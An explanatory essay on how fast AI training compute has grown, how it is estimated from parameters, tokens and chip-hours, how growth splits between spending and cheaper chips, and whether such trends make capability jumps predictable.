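# How fast AI training compute has grown and whether hardware trends make capability jumps predictable

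## Training compute, capability jumps and what it would mean to predict them

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. It describes compute as especially important for the most advanced systems, whose general performance improves predictably as developers use more of it. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth has been regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate, but it is a separate question whether the resulting systems can still surprise us when their main input grows steadily.

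Some results of training are easier to predict than others. A developer may know in advance, within a narrow margin, how well a model will predict text, but have no idea whether it will be able to break into a computer network.

### Counting computation

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No developer gets the full speed out of a large cluster, because moving data between chips takes time. If 100,000 H100s ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest actual training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶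 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Developers do this arithmetic in stages. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

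Running a trained model, which is called inference, also uses compute. Since late 2024 the leading developers have built "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and so need far more inference compute per question. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements have come increasingly from this extra inference compute and from reinforcement learning and similar late-stage training techniques. A forecast based only on pre-training compute will therefore miss part of what makes models better.

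Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Forecasters often multiply this improvement by the growth in training compute to get a single number, effective compute. If a new model uses ten times the FLOP of its predecessor, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth three of the old ones, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, is built on effective compute but warns that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores the possibility that an improvement helps large models more than small ones.

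### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Writers on compute may express the same growth rate as the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year, the time it takes to double, or the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) it gains in a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Mixing these measures causes much confusion.

The base-ten logarithm of a yearly growth factor is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Fivefold yearly growth is log₁₀ 5 = 0.70 OOM a year. A doubling is log₁₀ 2 = 0.30 OOM, so at that rate it takes 0.30 ÷ 0.70 of a year, or about 5.2 months. In general, the doubling time in months is about 3.6 divided by the OOMs per year.

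The table applies the conversions to Moore's law and to three growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026. The next paragraphs explain these four rates.

| Quantity | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
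| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Transistors on a chip under Moore's law | 1.41 | 0.15 | 2 years | 6.6 years |

OOMs are practical because they can be added, whereas growth factors have to be multiplied. Rates that look similar in the second column produce very different growth over five years. At 0.7 OOM a year, compute grows by 3.5 OOMs, a factor of about 3,000. At the pace of Moore's law, it grows by 0.75 OOM, a factor of less than six.

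### Moore's law, better chips and more chips

People often cite Moore's law, the best-known hardware trend, when they hear that computing power drives AI. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling about every two years, the version most people now quote. Moore's law is an observed trend in the number of transistors the industry fits on a chip, not a law of physics. Chip speed and price have tended to improve as that number has grown, but neither has to improve at the same rate.

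Training compute has grown much faster than chip speed because developers can also use more chips and train for longer. Suppose chip speed rises 1.41-fold in a year, in line with Moore's law, and a developer wants five times as much compute as the year before. More chips or a longer training run would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.5 (5 ÷ 1.41). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies hardware quantity as probably the largest driver of growth in frontier training compute since 2018.

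Training compute can grow through better chips, which are limited by what engineers can design and manufacture, or through more chips, which are limited by how much investors will spend and how much electricity a site can draw. Both funding and power supply can change within a budget year. The "hardware trend" in AI is therefore largely a spending trend, and forecasters who treat it as a property of the technology will be too confident in it.

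### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend on the same measure. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures the size of a jump as the number of years of progress at the old rate that would have brought the same improvement. Computer chess ratings, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Drawing the old trend takes judgment, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so two careful people can extend the same data points differently.

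Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress fails when earlier progress was zero. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes such cases and checks whether a broader measure, such as the number of scooters of any make, also jumped. The same problem arises in AI. Researchers call a skill emergent when it is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. On a measure of that skill alone, almost any appearance looks like a jump, whether or not a broader measure also moved abruptly.

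A jump also differs from a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of ability, the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning puzzles in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anyone claiming that a jump occurred therefore has to specify which measure they are using.

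A jump in a test score, a jump in overall ability and a jump in effects on the world are different things. Test scores are the most misleading of the three, because a steady rise in ability does not produce a steady rise in scores. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built for the same study, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and the model's chance of answering correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). On a question with steepness 1, a model four units below the question's difficulty answers correctly 2% of the time. Successive two-unit gains in ability raise that to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A large jump in score in the middle of a test's range can therefore come from ordinary progress, while near the top a large jump in ability may barely change the score.

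Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, shows how much the three kinds of jump can differ. Some observers doubted that the model was special because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to tests on which both models were already close to the highest possible score. Some comparisons had also used an early, weaker version of Mythos. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including newer and harder ones, into a single index of cybersecurity skill. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index mostly covers the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage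 of a known flaw, so it is evidence of a jump in that skill but not much evidence about the model's other abilities.

Effects on the world are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. It is unclear how much of this increase came from Mythos Preview's greater ability, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for flaws. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

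The practical effects of AI can change more slowly or more suddenly than its capabilities. A sudden gain in medical AI may reach patients slowly, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years of approval, integration and staff training before hospitals use them widely. Gradual progress can also have sudden effects, since a slight improvement may bring wide adoption to a tool that used to fail slightly too often to be useful. Rob Wiblin makes the general point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. *GATE* separately models three steps at which steady growth can become uneven: the conversion of investment into effective compute, of effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and of those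 tasks into economic output.

### Four things one might predict

Predicting a capability means stating, before the model exists, how it will be measured, what value the model will reach and the margin of error. A curve that fits past results well is useless as a forecast if it misses later ones, so forecasting methods need to be tested on results that weren't used to fit them. This can be done with old data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how far each one missed the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

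A forecaster can aim at four targets, and there is no reason to expect equal success with all of them.

**Loss** is a model's average error when it predicts text. It is calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here equals 4, as if the model were always guessing among four equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on this measure as the key to understanding advances in AI as a whole. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training,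 but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, are used to forecast a model's loss from its training compute. Forecasting the loss of next year's best model requires a guess about what developers will build. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same body of the company's own code, and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Extending the older trend by calendar date would have badly overestimated the loss of recent models, but that error alone would not be evidence against scaling laws.

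Loss is only distantly related to what users care about, so forecasters also track scores that combine many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Combining tests evens out the quirks of each one, but the score still depends on which tests are included. An index weighted toward mathematics and programming will move with developers' efforts to improve models in those subjects.

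A forecast can target **one particular skill**, such as adding large numbers reliably or writing a working exploit. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that single skills can appear abruptly while general performance improves smoothly. It compared the two to daily weather and seasonal averages, which are easier to predict. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely changes. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such changes are. Predicting particular skills matters a great deal for safety because the dangerous abilities people worry about are specific ones.

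**The date of a milestone** might be the year in which a model's time horizon passes one working month. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A predicted date is subject to the errors in every estimate behind it. Suppose, generously, that only training compute matters and that a milestone needs 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more of it than today's models had. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, or about fivefold, the wait is 3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3 years. If the requirement could be anywhere from 2 to 4 OOMs, the wait could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.7 years. If growth also slows to 0.4 OOM a year, the upper end rises to ten years. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about 1.4 years at the faster growth rate and 2.5 years at the slower one.

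## Measuring how fast training compute has grown

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders estimate it by counting the operations a model's design requires or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Researchers then fit a line through many of these estimates to get a growth rate, which depends a good deal on which models and years they include. Published rates for periods of several years since 2010 range from about twofold to more than tenfold a year.

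### Two ways to estimate one training run

The counting method starts from the model's weights, also called parameters, and from its training tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4 FLOP, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

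training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*, used the same factors: 2 for a multiplication plus an addition, and 3 for the forward and backward passes together. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

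The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics chips when it had no better information. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took five to six days to train on two graphics chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At 33% utilisation, the estimate is about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Among the examples that OpenAI worked both ways, the two methods disagreed most, by about 40%, for a project that trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design.

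Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, to apply both methods to it. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the counting method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, at a utilisation between 38% and 43%. An H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40, or 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

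The second figure is 16% higher, probably mostly because of lost time. Utilisation measures how fast the chips work during training, but the chip-hours also include time spent replacing failed parts and restarting the run. Meta reported that more than 90% of the time in one 54-day period went to useful training. If the run lost a tenth of its chip-hours, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The counting method also leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ is slightly too low. A 16% gap matters little for measuring growth, because at fivefold a year, training compute grows by that much in about a month.

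### Where the estimates go wrong

Most leading developers publish much less than Meta did. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine entries as high-precision, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight entries had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because of how well the models performed and how much hardware their developers owned.

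For the other models, Epoch AI used whatever evidence it could find. It estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from comments by Anthropic that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which gave a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. For several more models, it estimated compute from test scores. It used models of known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score. To check this method, it hid the known compute of one model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

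Training compute estimates inferred from test scores are accurate enough to place a model on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but they can't be used to study whether compute predicts test scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on the extra inference compute they use.

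Guesses about a model's size have even wider margins. Thompson, who maintains a table of model sizes, describes a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. Li measured how well 89 models of known size recalled facts, then used recall to infer the size of models whose developers hadn't disclosed it. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Putting that interval into the counting formula gives a ninefold range for training compute, before adding the uncertainty about how many tokens OpenAI used.

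Even an exact parameter count can lead to an overestimate of training compute if the model is a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them, and the skipped blocks require no arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the right estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times as high. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that error equals nearly two years of growth.

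The hardware method can similarly go wrong if it uses the wrong top speed for the chip. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so one chip has several top speeds. Epoch AI's guidelines therefore require the number format as well as the chip type, and note that most developers used 32-bit numbers before 2019. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, uses a top speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100, four times the chip's 16-bit speed. It then assumes that training hardware runs 80% of the time and delivers a tenth of its rated speed, which leaves 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about a third of the 16-bit speed. The training times it calculates for recent models average 1.05 times the reported times, with a range from 0.69 to 1.76, because the high top speed and low utilisation cancel out. Combining the same top speed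 with Meta's 40% utilisation would give an answer four times too high.

The usual formula also misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model generates attempts at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the developer may train on only some of them. An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out all of this work. The same problem arose years ago with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, which used most of its training compute to simulate the games that produced its training data. For language models, the omission has become serious only recently. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stages after pre-training, on a smaller model. An estimate that covered only pre-training would therefore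 miss the stages OpenAI had focused on most.

Finally, nearly all datasets count only the final training run and leave out the many smaller experiments that developers run first to decide how to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Most of that probably went to research, experiments and unreleased models rather than the final runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly pre-training run. Training compute, as usually counted, is therefore a poor measure of what a developer spent to learn how to build a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the total compute that each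 of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference.

Random errors in these estimates have little effect on the measured growth rate, because some estimates are too high and others too low. An error that grows over time biases the rate. Suppose the estimates for 2020 are correct but those for 2026 are half what they should be, because they omit reinforcement learning. The missing factor of two is 0.3 OOM over six years, or 0.05 OOM a year, so a measured rate of fivefold a year would really be 5.6-fold. The omission would have to be much larger to change the overall trend substantially, but one this size would seriously distort a comparison between two successive models.

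### From single estimates to a growth rate

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore fit the equation

log₁₀(training compute) = *a* + *b* × year

and choose *a* and *b* so that the squared vertical distances between the models and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope *b* is the growth in OOMs a year. Two models are enough for a crude version. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, estimated compute rose from 3.15 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.82 OOMs in 2.8 years. The slope is 0.65 OOM a year, which is 4.5-fold growth.

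In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the uncertainty in the slope by drawing 1,000 random samples from their list of models, with repeats allowed, and fitting a new line to each. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because they thought most of their estimates were accurate to within a factor of about two. They took the middle 95% of the resulting slopes as their confidence interval. This interval shows how much the slope would change with a different draw of similar models, but not whether the list contains the right kind of model for the question.

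Growth rates are much less certain when measured over shorter periods. If the number of models and their scatter around the trend line stay the same, halving the period doubles the uncertainty of the slope. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.7 to 4.6. For the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, the estimate was similar, at 4.4-fold a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. Compute would double every 20 months at the lower end of that interval, about as fast as transistor counts under Moore's law, and every 3.4 months at the upper end.

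MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, quote a growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 but point out this wide interval. They write that most estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal, and that some may depend on assumptions about other trends, such as the pace of algorithmic improvement. The warning is fair, but the interval covers only a little over two years and includes all notable models, which vary enormously in size. It is a good reason to doubt claims that growth has just sped up or slowed down, but a weaker reason to doubt the rate over a decade.

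### Why the first estimate was tenfold a year

OpenAI's 2018 analysis made the growth of training compute widely known. It covered well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves OpenAI's original wording, in which the doubling time was 3.5 months and Moore's law would have produced only a twelvefold increase.

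Training compute did not keep growing at OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, relied on OpenAI's rate and assumed that the trend had continued, though its latest data point was still AlphaGo Zero. It predicted that within a year a project would use about 10²⁵ FLOP, its estimate of the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years. GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the essay and used about a thirtieth of that amount.

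Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, or about 1.5-fold a year, roughly in line with Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months in most systems, or 4.3-fold a year. They treated 16 very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate group. These models began with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, but their compute grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, or 2.3-fold a year.

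To find out why OpenAI's rate was so much higher, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the models in their own dataset from the years OpenAI had studied. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so the difference came from the unusual period OpenAI had studied rather than an error in its arithmetic. They offered two possible explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a few rich companies may have started a new and more expensive class of model in 2015. In the second case, OpenAI would have drawn one line through both classes, making growth look steeper than it was in either.

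They preferred the second explanation, partly because a sudden change in funding could account for the very large models. But the evidence for a separate class is thin. They first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changed the growth rates little, but that does not show that there were two classes.

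### Record-setters, top tens and typical models

Sevilla and colleagues tried measuring growth at the frontier using only models that set a new record for training compute, but advised against relying on this method because a single unusually large project can distort the result. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute in 2017 that few later models used more. When the team removed these two, the number of record-setting models since 2016 rose from seven to nine, and the trend became noticeably faster.

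Epoch AI, where Sevilla continued this work, adopted a more robust definition in 2024. It counted a model as a frontier model if its training compute was among the ten highest of all models released up to that point. By this definition, frontier training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The earlier definition of a large-scale model gave 3.7-fold a year on the same data. Changing the cut-off had far less effect, with growth between 5.1-fold and 5.5-fold a year for every cut-off from the top five to the top 20.

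Epoch AI also found strong evidence that frontier growth had slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. One possible reason is that researchers could at first expand quickly on small groups of existing chips, whereas runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. The 4.2-fold figure also depends on excluding the two AlphaGo systems. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3-fold a year. Compounded over five years, the two rates differ by a factor of more than three.

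The training compute of all notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, almost twice as fast as the frontier of AI as a whole. Language models started small, so they had room to catch up. They reached the overall frontier around the middle of 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, and from then on the compute of the ten largest grew 5.0-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 3.1 to 7.3). Projecting 9.5-fold growth for another five years would have given a 77,000-fold increase, compared with about 3,100-fold at the slower rate.

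Training compute at individual developers grew at close to the overall rate. Epoch AI estimated that it grew about fivefold a year for the top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold a year for Meta's, with wide margins of error. The estimate for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone was 10.9-fold a year, but it was based on only five models and its uncertainty interval ran from 4.0 to 62.6.

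Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year. As a check, it started from GPT-3 and projected the compute of later models at the two rates. For the largest model of March 2023, the projection was between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023, it was between 4 and 8 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI had used both models to measure the growth rates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Data from before GPT-3 would have given annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. For March 2023, those rates imply anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4 but spans a factor of nine.

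Newer data have not changed the estimate much. On its trends page of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the top five language models has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The total growth since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found that the rate hardly changed when it used the top five, ten or 15 models, or when it varied the starting year from 2017 to 2019.

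| Source | Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | about 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems without the largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
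| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

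Measuring growth by the median model gives very different results. Clancy and Naugle calculated the median training compute of models in Epoch AI's dataset for each year from 2023 to 2025. It rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, from 6.33 × 10²² to 3.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 1.35-fold in 2025, to 4.08 × 10²⁴. They attributed the first increase to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models and used 1.35 as their growth factor for the future.

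Their supplement also lists the mean and the maximum for each year, so one can calculate growth in three ways from the same models:

| Measure | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Yearly average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 48-fold | 1.35-fold | 8.0-fold |
| Mean | 3.0-fold | 6.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Maximum | 0.76-fold | 13-fold | 3.2-fold |

Growth in the median almost stopped in 2025, while growth in the maximum fell in 2024 and then rose sharply. None of these yearly figures is a reliable basis for forecasting, because the maximum depends on one model a year and the median depends on which small models happen to be in the dataset. The second problem got worse over these years because the number of models with a compute estimate fell from 65 to 48 and then to 37. If small academic models drop out of the sample, the median rises even if nobody trains a larger model.

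The rules of the dataset make such shifts likely. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for instance, it is highly cited, achieves a record result or has many users, and recent models have had little time to collect citations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports at least 324 models that probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 qualified as notable. Epoch AI knew the training compute of 44 of the 70 notable models from 2023. It also counts models that share one pre-training run as a single model, so the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3, has no separate entry. Models that companies keep to themselves never appear in the dataset.

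The trend among the top five or ten models is the best of these measures for forecasting what the most capable systems will be able to do, because it tracks the relevant models and no single project dominates it. The median is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much compute an ordinary research group needs to keep up.

### The largest known training run

In mid-2026 Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, or 4.2-fold growth a year. That is slower than fivefold because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020. If the top-five trend rose 10,000-fold and ended near Grok 4, it must have started around 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

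The record for training compute has hardly moved since early 2025. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known.

Such a run may nevertheless have taken place, since the hardware for it exists. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's trends page, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Several leading developers disclose neither the size of their models nor their chip-hours, so a run of that size could remain unknown or appear in the datasets much later.

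Developers may also have chosen to spend their compute differently, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Grok 4 gave others little reason to rush into larger pre-training runs. Transformer reported that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

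The long-run growth rate is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Suppose compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year for six years and then did not grow for one. The average over the seven years would be 0.6 OOM a year, or fourfold growth, still at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The 10,000-fold figure seems to have the same limitation. At fivefold a year, such an increase takes 5.7 years, so the most recent models behind it probably date from around the end of 2025. A forecaster who starts from "fivefold a year since 2020" has a fairly good estimate of the average pace over those years, but little evidence about the pace in 2026.

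## Separating higher spending from cheaper chips

Developers can get more training compute by paying more for it, or by waiting until the same money buys more. A forecaster needs to know how much each has contributed, because growth in spending can stop much more abruptly than improvement in chips. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

### Dividing the growth by money and by machinery

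A model's training compute equals the money spent on the run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in training cost × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that price-performance has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and cheaper computation adds 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. If developers stopped raising the budgets of their largest runs, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year.

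*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates almost the same growth in investment, 3.57-fold a year, by dividing fivefold yearly compute growth by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. This figure is the compute growth that better hardware doesn't explain, so confirming that spending rose that fast requires a separate estimate of spending.

One can also ignore money and look at the machines:

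growth in compute = growth in number of chips × growth in speed per chip × growth in length of run

Epoch AI found that training runs of frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 3.6 for more and faster chips. In a separate analysis of data from 2018 onwards, Epoch AI estimated that more chips contributed about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, longer runs a third and faster chips the rest. Utilisation may also have improved 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had the data needed to estimate this.

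The two divisions are consistent. A longer run costs more even on the same chips, so the 3.5-fold growth in cost comes from runs that are 1.4 times as long and clusters that are 2.5 times as expensive. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much speed, the new cluster is 3.7 times as fast as the old one, close to the 3.6 from the machinery calculation.

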